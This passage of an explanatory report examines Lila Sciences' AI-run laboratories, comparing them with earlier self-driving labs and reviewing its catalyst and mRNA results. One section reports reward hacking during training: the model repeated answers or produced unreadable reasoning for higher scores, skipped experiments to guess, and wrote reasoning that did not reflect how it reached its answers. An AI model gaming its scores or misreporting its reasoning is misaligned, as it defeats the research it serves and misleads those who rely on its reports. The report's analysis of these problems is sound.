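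Beam may have conceded too much, because a company that has measured 1,000 of a million possible coatings can still use a narrow model to predict the other 999,000. Lila, though, needs the reply to be right about transfer, meaning that broad training reduces the number of measurements needed in a new field. If Lila's model needs 1,000 measurements where a specialist model needs 10,000, Lila saves 9,000 in every new field, but if both need about 10,000, the broad training has gained it little.

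Transfer also depends on whether Lila can pool its results. Lila says every experiment in its network becomes a training signal for the whole system. Taken literally, this would include customers' experiments, which is hard to reconcile with Lila's promise that customers keep control of their data.

### When the score or the reasoning misleads

Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a laboratory might search for a molecule that makes cells produce a glowing protein, and score each well by its brightness. A molecule that glows by itself would score highly even if it had no effect on the cells. Repeating the test would give the same wrong answer, so the laboratory would need a second kind of measurement to find the mistake.

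Beam agreed that reward hacking is a serious concern in physical experiments, though his examples were of other odd behaviour during training. Sometimes the model repeated its final answer over and over or produced unreadable reasoning, and for unknown reasons this occasionally earned a higher score. In other cases it wrote that it did not need an experiment and went straight to an answer.

Skipping an experiment is efficient when the model can predict the result correctly, and Beam said the strategy sometimes works. But a model that learns to skip experiments on problems whose answers Lila already has may then guess on new ones. This would also defeat the purpose of the laboratory, because skipped experiments produce no new data.

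The written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Beam called it "an unreliable narrator", because the computation happens inside the model and the text is only its output. This limits what Lila's experiments can validate. If a coating seals well, the measurement confirms that the recipe works, but the explanation in the trace may still be wrong, and training on the trace could reinforce the mistake. A model that scores each step, like the one in *SCI-PRM*, might catch some bad explanations, although the model being trained could learn to exploit that score too. Beam said Lila is still working out how much to rely on the reasoning, and how much on the experiment alone, when nobody knows the right answer.

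### Choosing questions without a fixed goal

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at answering questions, but someone still has to decide which questions are worth asking. Lila has given this problem to Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher who previously led an open-endedness team at OpenAI. Stanley defines open-endedness as a search that branches in many directions and produces interesting discoveries indefinitely. His main example is evolution, which produced birds, mushrooms and bacteria without aiming at any of them.

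Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes the company's nine-person open-endedness team, built since 2025. One member, Thomas Sheppard, once worked for a synthetic diamond company that threw away batches that looked poor. He kept analysing some of the strange ones, and they turned out to be what the company needed. A system that only pursues higher scores would have discarded them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly warns that a system built only for immediate expected impact may reject an unlikely path to a major discovery.

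The team's basic tool is the quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for good solutions of many different kinds. Sheppard compares it to listing the best restaurant in San Francisco at each price in each neighbourhood, instead of only the best one overall. In a project like Amazon's search for coolants, such an algorithm could keep the best candidate from each chemical family, so the researchers would have alternatives if the overall winner proved toxic or too expensive. The team is also writing software that tracks a language model's earlier ideas and prompts it for different ones. The team's projects include mRNA medicines and quantum dots.

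Finding variety is easier than recognizing what is interesting. Instruments can measure the strength of a seal, but not whether a strange result deserves another month of work. Stanley told Tech Brew (2025) that creativity is "not something that happens reliably". He has studied it since 2007, when he and his students built Picbreeder, a website where people pick images they like and the software produces variations. Stanley once turned an alien face into a racing car this way, without having a goal in mind. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a study with researchers at MIT and New York University, tested whether AI agents could search in the same open-ended way and concluded that the agents still lack something important in human creativity.

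Stanley's team planned to publish several papers in autumn 2026, along with a white paper on how to judge whether an idea is interesting. Open-ended search may conflict with Lila's other priorities. Lila says it has optimized its platform above all to shorten the time from a hypothesis to a validated, working result, and a search with no fixed goal will often look slow by that measure. People still have to decide how much laboratory time to give open-ended search.

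## How Lila compares with earlier self-driving laboratories

Most self-driving laboratories before Lila did one job each. Researchers set a single goal and a range of ingredients and conditions, and an algorithm searched within that range. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that learned to grow carbon nanotubes at a chosen rate and another that tuned quantum dots. Such searches usually use Bayesian optimization, which sometimes picks an uncertain candidate over a safer one.

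Suppose the strongest coating so far has a strength of 6, and a chemist has two untested recipes. Recipe A closely resembles earlier coatings, and the model gives equal odds to a strength of 6.1 or 6.3. Recipe B has an unfamiliar ingredient, and the model gives equal odds to 3 or 8. Recipe A has the higher average, 6.2 against 5.5, but a common version of Bayesian optimization ranks recipes by their expected improvement:

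EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f*)]

Here f(x) is the strength of recipe x, f* is the best strength so far, and E is the average over the possible results. A recipe weaker than the current best counts as zero gain, because the chemist can keep using the old one. Recipe A would gain 0.1 or 0.3, an average of 0.2. Recipe B would gain 0 or 2, an average of 1, so the laboratory tests B first. If B turns out to have a strength of 3, the laboratory has used up one well and has evidence against the new ingredient.

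This works well within the range the researchers have set. It can't add an ingredient they left out, or suggest that the packaging needs a different kind of seal.

### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is probably the best-known self-driving laboratory, partly because chemists disagreed about what it had made. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and the laboratory had to find a way to make each one (*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, 2023).

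For each target material, the A-Lab used a model trained on published recipes to propose up to five recipes based on similar materials, and a second model to choose the heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so software could use the pattern to estimate how much of the product was the target. A recipe counted as a success if the target made up more than 50% of the product.

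If every recipe fell short, another algorithm proposed new ones. It combined calculated reaction energies with a record of which ingredients had already reacted with each other, rather than using Bayesian optimization, and avoided routes that stalled. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first ingredients formed intermediate compounds that had little energy left to drive the last reaction. The algorithm found a route that left almost ten times as much energy for that reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%.

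The A-Lab's robots tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. The team originally reported 41 successes from 58 targets, but the corrected paper gives 36 from 57. Thirty of the 36 came from the initial recipes, which were based on published work, so the closed loop added only six.

Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton disputed the original claims. Their 2024 paper with Leeman, Liu and colleagues, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One objection concerned disorder. In a crystal that mixes ordinary salt with potassium chloride, the sodium and potassium atoms share the same set of positions at random. Such mixtures are hard to calculate, so databases of predicted materials usually give each element its own positions. A predicted material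 can therefore look like a new compound even when chemists have long known the disordered version. The critics thought this had likely happened with two thirds of the A-Lab's successes.

They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. Some of its models fitted the measured patterns badly, and mixtures of known compounds explained others better. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the analysis was at a "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, agreed that the software had missed the disorder, though she thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal.

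Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied with additional data and accepted that a person could do a better analysis. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve without a person. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues later explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes out of 57. They also re-analysed the patterns by hand, which reviewers checked, and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive.

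The correction does not fully settle the argument, because the A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while critics can regard the same powder as a known compound. The figure of 36 is a reasonable count of targets made, but not of new materials. A similar mistake could do more harm at Lila, where a misinterpreted result may also become training data.

### Which of Lila's features are new

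Parts of Lila's design appeared earlier in several other projects. The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and his colleagues in Wales described in 2009, produced hypotheses about which yeast genes code for particular enzymes, then grew yeast strains to test them. The researchers confirmed its conclusions by hand. They used Adam to find explanations, whereas researchers normally use Bayesian optimization to improve a recipe.

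Zhu and colleagues describe a search for organic materials that emit laser light, in which one AI system coordinated laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. The laboratories made and tested more than 1,000 candidates and identified 21 top performers. Coscientist, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, searched the internet, read instrument manuals and wrote the code to run reactions that join carbon-based molecules. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, regard Coscientist as good evidence that such a system can work, but weak evidence of how it would perform at scale or over long periods without supervision.

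Cloud laboratories such as Emerald let scientists submit experiments over the internet for robots to carry out. Their service resembles what Lila offers customers, but the scientist using a cloud laboratory normally decides what to test.

| System | Who sets the question | Who chooses the experiments | Range of fields | Do results train a general model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Researchers choose the subject, and Adam proposes hypotheses | Adam | Yeast genetics | No |
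| A-Lab | Researchers | Recipe models and a search algorithm | Inorganic powders | No |
| Laser-emitter network | Researchers | A shared AI system | Organic laser materials | No |
| Coscientist | The user | GPT-4 agents | Chemistry | No |
| Emerald Cloud Lab | The customer | The customer | Biology and chemistry | No |
| Lila | Mostly staff and customers | AI, with some human review | Biology, chemistry and materials science | Yes, according to Lila |

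Closed loops, remote access, AI-generated hypotheses and language models that operate instruments all existed before Lila. So did institutions that work in many fields. The University of Toronto's research network for self-driving laboratories has 50 of them at the university alone, including one for medicinal chemistry, according to the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026). Lila differs more clearly in using results from many fields to train one general model. However, Lila has published less evidence for this part of its design than for any other, and its best-documented discovery did not depend much on that part.

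### A catalyst made almost entirely of palladium

Some machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen use an acidic membrane, so the catalyst for the oxygen half of the reaction must survive acid. Manufacturers rely almost entirely on iridium or ruthenium, both scarce. In March 2025, Latitude Media's *This superintelligence platform just raised 200m in seed funding* reported that Lila had found a catalyst without iridium within a couple of months of starting its autonomous laboratory. The article did not give the catalyst's composition or any test results.

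Lila's scientists published a much fuller account in September 2026, *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (Jenewein, Habib Zadeh and colleagues, 2026). They tested 2,942 metal oxides made from combinations of 26 elements, at a rate of about 240 a week. They deposited each batch as thin films whose composition varied from place to place, which gave 96 catalysts at a time. They measured how much metal each catalyst lost and its overpotential, the extra voltage it needed beyond the theoretical minimum.

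People did less than 10% of the work, measured by time. They moved samples between stations, started the instruments and reviewed proposed candidates, particularly in the early stages.

The search led to an unexpected family of palladium oxides. In the best catalyst, 99.91% of the metal atoms were palladium, with traces of indium and manganese. It therefore still relies on a platinum-group metal, as iridium and ruthenium catalysts do. The best candidates without platinum-group metals were rich in cobalt and failed in under four hours. Palladium is still a useful alternative to iridium, because mines produce more than ten times as much palladium, and demand from carmakers is falling as they switch to electric vehicles.

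Jenewein and colleagues then ran the leading catalysts for hundreds of hours. The indium-manganese version kept its overpotential below 0.5 volts for more than 1,000 hours, while plain palladium oxide rose above that level after about 200 hours and a version with nickel and tantalum after about 470. A ruthenium oxide film started slightly better, at 0.41 volts against 0.45, but began to peel after 615 hours. The indium-manganese catalyst also kept 96% of its palladium over 1,000 hours, while plain palladium oxide kept 87% over 828 hours.

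This laboratory result is promising but still far from a commercial machine. The long test did not include iridium oxide, the main material that Lila wants to replace. The repeat tests of the best catalyst covered only part of the 1,000 hours. All the tests ran at room temperature and a current of 10 milliamps per square centimetre, whereas commercial machines run hot and typically at a hundred or more times that current. All the authors work for Lila, which may seek patents on the work. However, an outside company measured the composition of the best catalyst, and Lila has released the data and code behind the main figures, so other researchers can check much of the analysis.

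The method was closer to those of earlier self-driving laboratories than Lila's broader plans might suggest. Conventional machine-learning models predicted each catalyst's performance from its composition. Several search rules, including one from Bayesian optimization, ranked the candidates. A language model chose which rule to follow in each round and picked among the top candidates, but it did not predict their performance.

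The researchers tested this combination by replaying the search on data they had already collected. Their agent found good trade-offs between voltage and metal loss faster than ordinary Bayesian optimization, which did about as well as choosing at random. A language model working alone did worse than random. The researchers also counted how many combinations of elements each method had to try to have a 90% chance of reaching one with palladium. The agent needed 11, while Bayesian optimization and random choice each needed 18. Active search, a simpler rule that looks for rare candidates that meet a target, needed 10.

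The agent's main advantage was therefore that nobody had to know in advance which rule would work best. The comparison may also overstate the agent's performance, because the agent had chosen many of the experiments in the data and the version of Bayesian optimization it was compared with barely beat random choice. A stronger test would run two new searches side by side with the same number of samples.

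### Longer-lasting mRNA and CAR-T therapy

Lila's main published result in biology concerns messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries the instructions for making a protein. Cells usually destroy mRNA within minutes or hours, so a longer-lasting version could allow smaller or less frequent doses. According to Lila's *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026), the company has made more than 950,000 mRNA sequences, tested them in living cells and fed the results back to its model.

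One of Lila's mRNA sequences codes for erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates red blood cell production. That sequence produced as much protein on day 15 as a benchmark sequence did on day 2. Lila also reported longer-lasting mRNA for five other proteins in human cells. It compared its designs with the best published sequences and acknowledges that it could not test the versions that drug companies keep secret.

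Lila then applied the work to CAR-T therapy. In the standard treatment, doctors remove a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, and engineer them to attack a particular target before returning them. Lila instead used fatty nanoparticles to deliver mRNA to T cells inside the body. The T cells use the mRNA to make a receptor that recognizes B cells, immune cells that can cause cancer or autoimmune disease.

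Three Lila scientists, none of them a CAR-T specialist, designed the first versions in two weeks. They tested these versions in cells and mice, then in non-human primates. Von Maltzahn had suggested the project, so people chose the question and ran much of the research. Lila says the work took less than six months and cost about a tenth as much as a conventional program, but it has not published the calculation.

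The primate result is harder to assess than the catalyst because the text of Lila's article is inconsistent with the caption to its own chart. According to the text, B cells fell to almost zero by day 4 and stayed there until day 14. According to the caption, they stayed near zero until day 7 but had returned to 45% of their starting level by day 14, compared with 146% in animals that received the competing mRNA. Lila's result is still much better than the competitor's by the caption's figures.

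Lila does not name the competing mRNA or give the number of animals, the dose or any side effects. It does not make clear whether both kinds of mRNA were delivered in the same nanoparticles. If they were not, the particles could explain some of the difference. Ordinary variation between animals could also explain some of it if each group had only a few. Lila presented the work at a gene therapy conference in May 2026 and acknowledges that it has not been independently peer reviewed.

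Mirai Bio (2026), another company created by Flagship, presented a similar approach at the same conference. It also used nanoparticles to give T cells in primates a receptor against B cells, and B-cell numbers fell for at least seven days after a single dose. The general approach was therefore not unique to Lila. Lila's stronger claim is that its mRNA works for longer, and the best support for that would be a full paper with data from both companies.

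### What counts as an experiment or a discovery

Alongside his figure of hundreds of thousands of experiments, von Maltzahn wrote that Lila's systems had driven "thousands of discoveries", but he defined neither term. The number of experiments depends heavily on what counts as one, as Lila's mRNA work shows. Lila says its collection of tested sequences grew about 17-fold in a year to 950,000, which means it held roughly 56,000 a year earlier. If each sequence counts as an experiment, this project alone added almost 900,000 in a year. If Lila pooled many sequences in each container, it could instead count each container as one experiment, and the total would be far smaller.

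The number of discoveries in the catalyst project also depends on the definition, and could range from one to almost 3,000. Lila tested 2,942 oxides, and 1,125 of them were active enough and gave a measurable metal loss. It selected two palladium-based leads, and one of them stayed below 0.5 volts for 1,000 hours.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. A robot can complete a test that is invalid because the sample was faulty, and a valid test can still give a result that a second test contradicts. Lila's catalyst paper gives most of the numbers needed for this breakdown, but the company-wide totals do not. Zhu and Cai warn that company announcements in general often lack full totals, fair comparisons and independent replication.

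### The missing commercial breakthrough

Sceptics argue that AI has found many candidate materials but hardly any products. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Google DeepMind's GNoME project, which announced hundreds of thousands of predicted materials in 2023. The author knew of no new material that had come out of the project. The author also doubts that Lila and similar companies treat a shortage of experimental data as their main problem, because of the mix of AI and laboratory jobs they advertise. Job advertisements are weak evidence of a company's priorities, particularly now that Lila has published a data set of thousands of catalysts.

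The lack of products is a stronger objection, because finding candidates faster does little to solve the problems of cost, durability and large-scale production. Lila's answer is to estimate costs from the start, but the catalyst search did this only in part. It excluded iridium and ruthenium at the outset, but ranked candidates by voltage and metal loss rather than cost. Jenewein and colleagues list cost and supply-chain resilience as possible criteria for future searches.

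John Gregoire, who supervised the catalyst project with Gómez-Bombarelli, told Latitude Media that what the model learned from finding a catalyst might eventually be worth more than the patent on it. If he is right, Lila could succeed without a famous material of its own, but only if its model can apply what it learns in one field to others.

Amazon's December 2026 agreement with Lila is the best commercial evidence so far, but Amazon is paying for research, and Lila has not announced a material or medicine that is on sale. Lila also has competition on one of its first problems for Amazon, finding cooling fluids for data centers. The Acceleration Consortium says it has already produced a company that finds these fluids about 100 times faster than conventional methods.
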